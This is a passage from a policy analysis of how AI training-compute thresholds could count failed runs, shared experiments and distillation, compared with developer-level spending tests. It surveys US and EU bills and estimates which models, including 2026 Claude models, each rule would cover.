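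Equal division avoids double counting, but developers could very easily exploit it by releasing more models. If the developer released only the larger model, all the shared compute would count toward that model, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Releasing both models would lower the larger one's total to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and adding eight tiny models would lower it to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Diluting the total is more expensive under proportional division, because another model takes on a large share only if its own final run is large. The second model would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to bring the first below 10^26. The sums are also simple, because every model has the same counting multiplier:

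1 + S ÷ T = 1 + (8 × 10^25) ÷ (5 × 10^25) = 2.6

The method assumes that experiments help models in proportion to the size of their final runs. This assumption can be badly wrong, because a developer might do most of its research to get good results from a small, cheap model. The larger model's total also depends on models that don't exist yet. It is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP until the developer trains the smaller one, and 1.04 × 10^26 afterwards. A provider in the EU has to estimate its total before the main run starts, so it would have to guess what else it was going to train.

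Counting the shared experiments toward the first model released gives a total that doesn't change later, but the developer chooses which model that is. It could even release a small model first for this purpose, trained with 10^24 FLOP and with a total of 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and then release both of its main models with only their final runs counted. Counting the experiments toward the largest model would prevent this, but the developer may not have trained that model yet.

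Developers build models in families. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger one called Behemoth. If a regulator counted teacher models' compute, it would have to decide whether to count all of Behemoth's toward each student model. Counting all of it seems right here, because each student could learn from the whole teacher.

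Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate "model families" or developers instead of individual models, at least where models are very similar, but they leave the details to others. If the two models in the example count as a family, their total is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone would still have to define a family, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to describe its models as unrelated.

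### Old, small and outside research

A developer can use the results of an experiment for years. Most language models still use the transformer architecture, which researchers first tested in 2017. A whole-project rule therefore needs a cut-off date, or developers would have to trace their research back indefinitely.

Suppose half of the shared experiments, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, were more than a year old when the larger model's final run began. If shared experiments within the window count in full toward that model, its total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP with a one-year window and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP with a two-year window. A developer could delay the final run until old experiments drop out of the count, though a long delay would usually cost it more than complying with the law.

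It is also unclear what date a window should be measured from. Casper and colleagues suggest a six-month window for a developer's own open releases, counted back from the date when development of the new model begins. That date is hard to identify at a company that does research continuously.

A minimum size would cut the record-keeping much further. If only runs above 10^25 FLOP counted, and each shared experiment was smaller, the abandoned run would be the only addition. Full charging would then give 6 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is probably the simplest way to count failed full-size runs without counting hundreds of ablations, but a developer could stop a doubtful run just before it reached the minimum. A window and a minimum size only determine how large S is, so the formulas in the table would still be needed.

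Joint ventures raise the same problem across companies. If two companies in a formal partnership shared the experiments and then each trained one of the two models, Casper and colleagues would treat them as one developer. Their definition would not cover companies that cooperated informally, and their principles leave crowdsourced training to later standards.

Casper and colleagues would also count research that a developer buys. Since the buyer may not know how much compute the seller used, they would let the buyer estimate it from the price and the market value of compute. At $2 per chip-hour for an H800 running at 25% utilisation, a $1 million dataset corresponds to at most about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the seller has ten customers, it can charge each of them much less than the dataset cost to make, so estimating from the price already divides the compute among the buyers. A developer that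 made the same dataset itself would have to count all of the compute, which gives it a reason to outsource the work.

Accountants have long had to deal with shared research costs. In published accounts, companies generally record research as an expense in the year they pay for it, without assigning it to particular products. International standards require them to treat some later development costs as an asset and spread the expense over several years. Under American tax rules, related companies that share research can split its cost according to the benefits each expects, which resembles proportional division. These methods mainly have to be consistent and open to audit, and they don't have to show how much each product owes to the research. A threshold on individual models would require that information for each model.

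### Setting the threshold on the developer

A regulator could avoid dividing shared experiments among models by adding up all the compute a developer uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models.

They argue, in part, that training compute is hard to define. They ask whether steps repeated after a failure should count twice, and whether a training technique that produces no noticeable gain should count at all. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a better architecture, then using it to train a new model with too little compute to pass the threshold. It isn't obvious whether the new model should also count as covered because of its predecessor, or what should happen if it goes on to discover another architecture.

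Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but they worry that different states would answer them differently, that developers would exploit the differences, and that regulators would spend their limited time auditing training runs without making anyone safer. The worked example supports the first worry, because the larger model would be above a threshold of 10^26 in a state that adopted full charging and below the same threshold in a state that adopted equal division.

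Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say a law could instead count only spending on compute. A failed run would count because the developer paid for it, and nobody would need to work out which model it helped.

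Ball and Ramakrishnan give other reasons for regulating developers that are unrelated to counting compute. Some risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model, as when poor security lets a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm. A law that applies to developers also doesn't need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, since it can require regular reports on whatever the company is training or using. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to update the threshold less often.

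### What the bills count

Several laws and bills now include a test of the developer's size, mostly in addition to a test of its models.

| Text | Test of the developer | Period | Test of a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | More than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development | Previous or current calendar year | None |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | At least $100 million of compute for foundation models | Previous 12 months | At least one with $5 million of compute |
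| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | At least $1 billion on AI development, and revenue above $50 million | Previous 36 months | More than 10^26 operations |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | At least $10 billion on AI development, and revenue above $5 billion | Previous 36 months | More than 10^26 operations |
| Anthropic's framework | More than $1 billion on AI research and development, or more than $500 million in AI revenue | Each year | More than 10^25 FLOP |
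| California and Illinois, "large" developers | Revenue above $500 million | Previous year in California, annual in Illinois | More than 10^26 operations |

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) comes closest to a threshold on a developer's yearly compute. It prices compute at American cloud rates at the time of use. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, the final runs in the worked example would cost about $90 million and $22 million. If the developer trained both models within the same 12 months, those two runs alone would exceed the bill's $100 million threshold.

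If the developer had trained the smaller model two years earlier, only the $90 million would remain, and the outcome would depend on whether the failed run and the experiments counted. The bill mentions neither. The abandoned run would cost about $45 million, and it could count if its weights were a "foundation model" under the bill. The experiments would cost $135 million, and a court could treat them as part of the computing behind the released models or leave them out. A threshold on the developer removes the need to divide compute between models, but its drafters still have to specify which compute to count.

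A committee approved the Michigan bill without amendment in September 2025, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists another referral a week later as the last action. An early text of New York's RAISE Act from the New York State Senate had similar dollar figures but no time limit, so a developer that kept training frontier models would eventually have passed $100 million no matter how little it spent each year.

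The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much clearer about failed runs. It plainly includes them, because it counts all amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, modification, security or evaluation, whether the company records them as an expense or an asset. It also counts safety testing, though this would matter only for a developer whose spending is close to the $1 billion threshold. Because the Act adds up spending over three years, a developer that spends $340 million a year would meet the threshold, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would require almost three times as much in a single year.

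Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the federal bill, from June 2026, would have identified the largest developers by revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check and doesn't require counting runs, but a revenue test would miss a well-funded company that hasn't started selling anything. Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators. The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

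Illinois adopted the same revenue test as California in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Both states count a company and its affiliates together. The coverage of California's law may still change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

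### Problems with a developer threshold

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as banking law's tests of common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham division would be easy to spot.

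This seems right for sham companies, but less so for real joint ventures. The FRONTIER Act adds up the spending of a developer and its affiliates, and affiliation depends on control. If two companies each owned half of a research venture and neither controlled it, the venture's spending might not count toward either. The definition of an affiliate also refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that might not cover a subsidiary that a company owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it could matter a great deal if it became law.

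A spending threshold can also miss capable developers that are small or efficient. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, each spent far less than $1 billion on R&D compute in the years Epoch AI studied. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest developers won't be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies, beyond making society better able to withstand misuse. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because the newest risks are likely to appear there first.

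Some allocation would still be needed. A company such as Google or Meta may use the same chips for language models, advertising systems and serving customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers only work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so the company would have to separate that work from the rest. This is a smaller problem than dividing experiments between models, because only companies near the threshold would need precise accounts. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on frontier research would exceed a $1 billion threshold under any reasonable division.

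Large developers also make many harmless models, and applying every duty to all of them would be wasteful. Under the Michigan bill, a developer's safety protocol would have to explain how the developer excludes models that pose little risk. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) keeps a threshold for models alongside the one for developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework.

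When a law combines the two tests, it matters again which runs count. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by its "original training run" and later changes, much as California does. A company could spend $10 billion on experiments and failed runs and still fall outside the bill if it never started training a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a possible law that would apply to developers that pass either test. It would cover that company because of its spending, and also a developer that spent less but put most of its compute into one very large final run.

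## Which models would each counting rule cover?

Counting known failed runs would not push any of the best-documented models over a legal threshold. A whole-project rule would cover many more models. These would probably include some of the most capable models released in 2026, since Anthropic disclosed in December that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### How a multiplier moves the threshold

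A wider rule covers a model if k × C is greater than T, where C is the compute of the model's final run, k is the counting multiplier and T is the threshold. This is equivalent to C being greater than T ÷ k, so if k were the same for every model, counting more runs would have the same effect as lowering the threshold. With a multiplier of 2, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on whole projects covers the same models as a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on final runs.

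Real multipliers differ between developers, which can also change how models rank by compute. Suppose one company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP in its final run and has a multiplier of 1.6, like SmolLM3's, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25. Another uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP in its final run but has a multiplier of 5.7, which is OpenAI's if its other work got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs. Its total is 1.14 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 on total compute then covers the smaller model and misses the larger one, which no threshold on final runs could do.

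Two models swap places when the one with the smaller final run has the higher multiplier and the multipliers differ by a bigger factor than the final runs. OpenAI's unadjusted multiplier of 10.4 is 6.5 times SmolLM3's 1.6, so in an extreme case a model could overtake one with six times its final-run compute. Even within one company, the multiplier k is the same for every model only if the company divides shared experiments in proportion to the final runs. If it counts them in full for each model, its smallest models have the highest multipliers.

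### Break-even multipliers for real models

The break-even multiplier, T ÷ C, is how much a model's count would have to grow for the model to reach the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

It would need a multiplier of about 3 to reach 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is already above the EU threshold and would need a multiplier of about 2.6 to reach 10^26.

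Both models are now old, but few good training compute figures exist for their successors. Leading companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The largest K2-Horizon model is one of the few big models of 2026 with a public training record. Its training compute is below 10^25 FLOPs, so it would need a multiplier above 10 to reach the American thresholds.

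Outsiders have to guess how much compute the Claude models used. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov suggests that models in the Claude Opus 4 series might use 450 billion parameters for each token and might have trained on 27 trillion tokens, or 60 for each of those parameters. By the parameter formula, that is about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP before any post-training. He lowered his earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 to fit Anthropic's disclosure, so the new guess adds no evidence for the disclosure.

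| Model | Final run (FLOP) | Multiplier needed for 10^25 | Multiplier needed for 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 50 | 500 |
| Marin's 32-billion-parameter model | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8.1 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Already above | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 series (a guess) | 7.3 × 10^25 | Already above | 1.4 |

The documented extra work falls far short of these multipliers. SmolLM3's ablations, abandoned run and debugging give it a multiplier of 1.6, but it would need 50. Marin's discarded cooldown, Bison, gives it a multiplier of 1.17, but it would need 8.1. The published experiments behind DeepSeek's five innovations would give DeepSeek-V3 a multiplier of about 1.16, but it would need 3. Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 added about 0.2% to that model's total.

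These figures are minimums, especially for DeepSeek and Meta, whose published accounts of their experiments are far from complete. But they show that a model has to be fairly close to a threshold before an ordinary amount of failed training would push it over. If Nesov's guess is about right, the Opus 4 models are that close, and a single run abandoned 40% of the way through would take one of them past 10^26.

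### Coverage at five multipliers

The table applies five multipliers to the same five models. It compares only training compute and doesn't account for other factors that determine whether a law applies to a model, such as when or where the developer released it.

| k | Final run that reaches 10^25 | Models above that size | Final run that reaches 10^26 | Models above that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
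| 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B, Opus 4 (guess) | 1.0 × 10^26 | None |
| 1.1 | 9.1 × 10^24 | The same two | 9.1 × 10^25 | None |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^24 | The same two | 5.0 × 10^25 | Opus 4 (guess) |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Those two and DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Opus 4 (guess), Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Those three and Marin's model | 1.0 × 10^25 | The same two |

A multiplier of 1 corresponds to the final-run rule. SmolLM3 would have a multiplier of 1.1 if its abandoned run were the only one counted besides the final run. A developer that abandons one full-length attempt and then succeeds has a multiplier of 2. The last two rows are close to the multipliers that MiniMax's and OpenAI's spending would imply if all research computing counted and every dollar of it bought the same number of operations.

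With a multiplier k of 10, the EU threshold would cover the model from Marin, an open project that nobody would list among the most advanced. Marin's real multiplier is probably far below 10, so a rule that counts the whole project's compute wouldn't cover it. But if a regulator tried to get the effect of a tenfold multiplier by cutting the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP, Marin would be covered. Lowering the threshold is equivalent to counting the whole project's compute only when k is the same for every developer.

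In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer's models would reach any given threshold about three weeks sooner with a multiplier of 1.1 than under a final-run rule. They would reach it five and a half months sooner with a multiplier of 2, eleven months sooner with 4 and a year and a half sooner with 10. For a developer whose runs are growing that fast, counting failed runs mostly changes when the law begins to apply. The effect lasts much longer if the developer's final runs stop growing just below the threshold.

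### How high a multiplier could failed runs produce?

The spending figures for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax imply multipliers of about 10, 8 and 4. These are almost certainly too high for a rule that adds only failed runs, because they include all of each company's other research. They are also based on dollars spent, and Denain and Wu warn that a dollar of research tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar of final training.

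That warning applies less to abandoned full-size runs. Such a run uses the same chips and much the same code as the run that replaces it, so it should get about as many operations per dollar while it lasts. The main reason to expect a lower multiplier is that failed runs are only part of the budget, and the calculation depends on how big a part. Let s be the final runs' share of spending and f the share of the remaining spending that went on failed runs. If failed runs are as efficient as final ones, then:

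k = 1 + f × (1 − s) ÷ s

The next table shows how large f would have to be for each model to reach its next threshold if its developer divided its budget as one of the three companies did.

| Model and threshold | OpenAI's split | Z.ai's split | MiniMax's split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, to reach 10^25 | 22% | 28% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, to reach 10^26 | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4 series (a guess), to reach 10^26 | 4% | 5% | 11% |

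No company has published f. The only public data for estimating it come from Hugging Face, whose abandoned SmolLM3 run took 27,648 of the 161,280 chip-hours used outside the main run, or 17%. If f were also 17% at a company with OpenAI's budget, the multiplier for failed runs would be about 2.6, right at Llama's break-even point. SmolLM3's own multiplier is only 1.1, because Hugging Face's other work was small compared with its main run.

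One bug in one small project is weak evidence about OpenAI, but the calculation shows that failed runs could matter. A company that spends nine dollars on other research for every dollar it spends on final runs could double its count without a high failure rate. But with MiniMax's split, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would reach 10^26 only if nearly half of the other spending went to failed runs, which is hard to believe.

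### How many models would a wider rule add?

The number of models a wider rule adds depends on how many have final runs just below the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. If a wider rule raised every model's count tenfold, the American threshold of 10^26 would cover all models with final runs above 10^25. Under the median forecasts, the number of models covered would roughly double, from 81 to 165.

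In April 2025, by contrast, about 30 models were above 10^25 and only about 2 were above 10^26, so a tenfold multiplier would have increased the number covered by the American threshold fifteenfold. The table's figures for other multipliers rest on the simplifying assumption that each doubling of the multiplier raises the number of models by the same percentage.

| k | Models above 10^26, April 2025 | Models above 10^26, end of 2028 |
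| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 81 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 83 |
| 2 | 4 or 5 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 124 |
| 10 | 30 | 165 |

The counting rule matters most when a threshold is near the largest runs, because most models are still below it. Once the leading developers are well past the threshold, a wider count mainly adds less advanced models. On these forecasts, in 2028 a multiplier of 1.1 would add two models out of more than eighty. Kumar and Manning's ranges are too wide for anyone to detect a change that small in the total.

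Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, compared with Kumar and Manning's 30 or so above the EU threshold of 10^25. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would therefore have covered about 11 times as many models. At the same rate, lowering it to 10^24 would have covered a little over 3 times as many, or roughly 100. This is only a rough guide because the two counts come from different datasets.

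Epoch AI made its own forecast of how many models would exceed 10^26. The first in its dataset was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment and the number of developers turned out much lower than the trend, there would be about 10 in 2027 and 61 in 2030. If they turned out much higher, there would be about 80 and 528. The high figure is at least eight times the low one in both years. Someone predicting a regulator's workload would learn more from the path of investment than from the counting rule.

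These projections cover "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and leave out unannounced models. They also count a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. A law that treats each version as a separate model would cover more models. A law like California's, which applies to developers as soon as they start a large enough run, could also cover companies missing from such lists because their only attempt failed.

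According to Epoch AI, a typical year has historically had about 3 notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If a regulator set a threshold just below the largest run, a tenfold multiplier on counted compute would cover about that many. But the number rises to 11 by 2030 in Epoch AI's median scenario, and to 56 in its most expansive one. If the number grows like this, how many models a threshold near the frontier covers will depend more on the counting rule.

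### Claude models below 10^26

The forecasts assume that the biggest models will keep taking more compute to train. In December 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to doubt that this holds for every leading company. As IT之家 reported, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The thread by backslashN quotes the statement that many used "considerably less", and adds that Anthropic has confirmed the figures include post-training.

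Under a final-run rule, the thresholds in California and New York don't cover most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure doesn't identify the models. Nesov thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26 and Opus 5.0 may have been too. He thinks the more powerful Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have been above it. If he is right, the American thresholds still cover Anthropic's best models but not the ones just behind them.

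Anthropic would need a safety framework even if only one of its models passed 10^26, because that model would make it a frontier developer under both state laws, and its revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 is far above the $500 million line for large developers. But the laws require transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold is exempt from both, however capable it is. The EU's 10^25 threshold should cover many of these models, though "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean less than 10^25 for the smallest.

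A final-run rule could miss more models over time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it doesn't limit the pace of its own research. None of that developer's models would then count as frontier models under a final-run rule. Nesov's guesses suggest a similar future. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and improvements since then have cut the compute needed to a third, an equally capable model would now take 10^26 FLOP, which is exactly at the limit.

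Kaplan also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence for part of the case for a whole-project rule, because if a company's advantage increasingly comes from work outside any one training run, a regulator will learn less and less about the company from the final run. It is weaker evidence for counting failed runs in particular. A regulator could also respond by lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has recommended since June. This would have the same effect as multiplying every model's compute by 10, and nobody would need to keep records of failed runs.

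### Would a whole-project rule cover them?

Kaplan's disclosure puts an upper limit on most models' final runs but doesn't include project totals, so the multiplier can't be calculated for any Claude model. Anthropic's spending allows a rough estimate of the average multiplier. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use.

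If H800s cost $2 per chip-hour and run at 25% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, so $5.93 billion would buy about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Divided among ten models, that would average 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP per project, well above the American thresholds. The average would be about 1.1 × 10^26 with the highest price and lowest utilisation that Denain and Wu consider for pre-training, and 4.9 × 10^26 with the lowest price and highest utilisation. Reinforcement learning can use chips much less efficiently, so the average could fall below 10^26 if most of the money went to it.

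The number of models is an invented round figure, and Anthropic uses several kinds of chips, which may perform more or fewer operations per dollar than an H800. A bigger problem is that the $5.93 billion includes the cost of running Claude for the company's own staff, which isn't training. If that took more than about 60% of the money, the average project in the main estimate would fall below 10^26 operations. Even so, a whole-project rule would probably cover many Claude models that a final-run rule would not.

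A fixed whole-project threshold would also cover more models each year, even if the models didn't change. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. That total includes spending on serving customers. But if research spending also quadruples every year while final runs stay about the same size, the multiplier nearly quadruples too. The threshold would then soon cover every model that a large company releases, even the smallest.

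None of this shows whether a rule that added only failed runs to the final run would cover Claude. A model with a final run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need another 5 × 10^25 in failed runs to reach 10^26, equivalent to one abandoned attempt of the same size. Anthropic may or may not have made such attempts. To find out, a regulator would need the company's total compute for each project, with the failed runs listed separately and some account of which ones produced weights that were used in a released model.

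Kaplan's figure also covers released models only. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, the latest of which scored 186.3 on the company's version of a general capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic uses the strongest of the three internally. If any of them took more than 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier model in California whether or not Anthropic releases it. The counting rule will not matter for future models far above the threshold, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run, postponed to January 2027, might take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

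### When a law has more than a compute test

A model's compute total doesn't always determine whether a law covers it. The European Commission can designate individual models below 10^25, so it could have considered DeepSeek-V3 without counting failed runs. Designation suits the occasional model that performs unusually well for its compute, but each model requires a separate decision. If most leading models fell below the threshold, the Commission would have to rely on these individual decisions to cover them.

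California and New York have no such power for individual models. Their revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose runs all stayed below 10^26 would be outside both laws and the FRONTIER Act. The threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, based on spending alone, would include that company under either counting rule if it spent enough on research.
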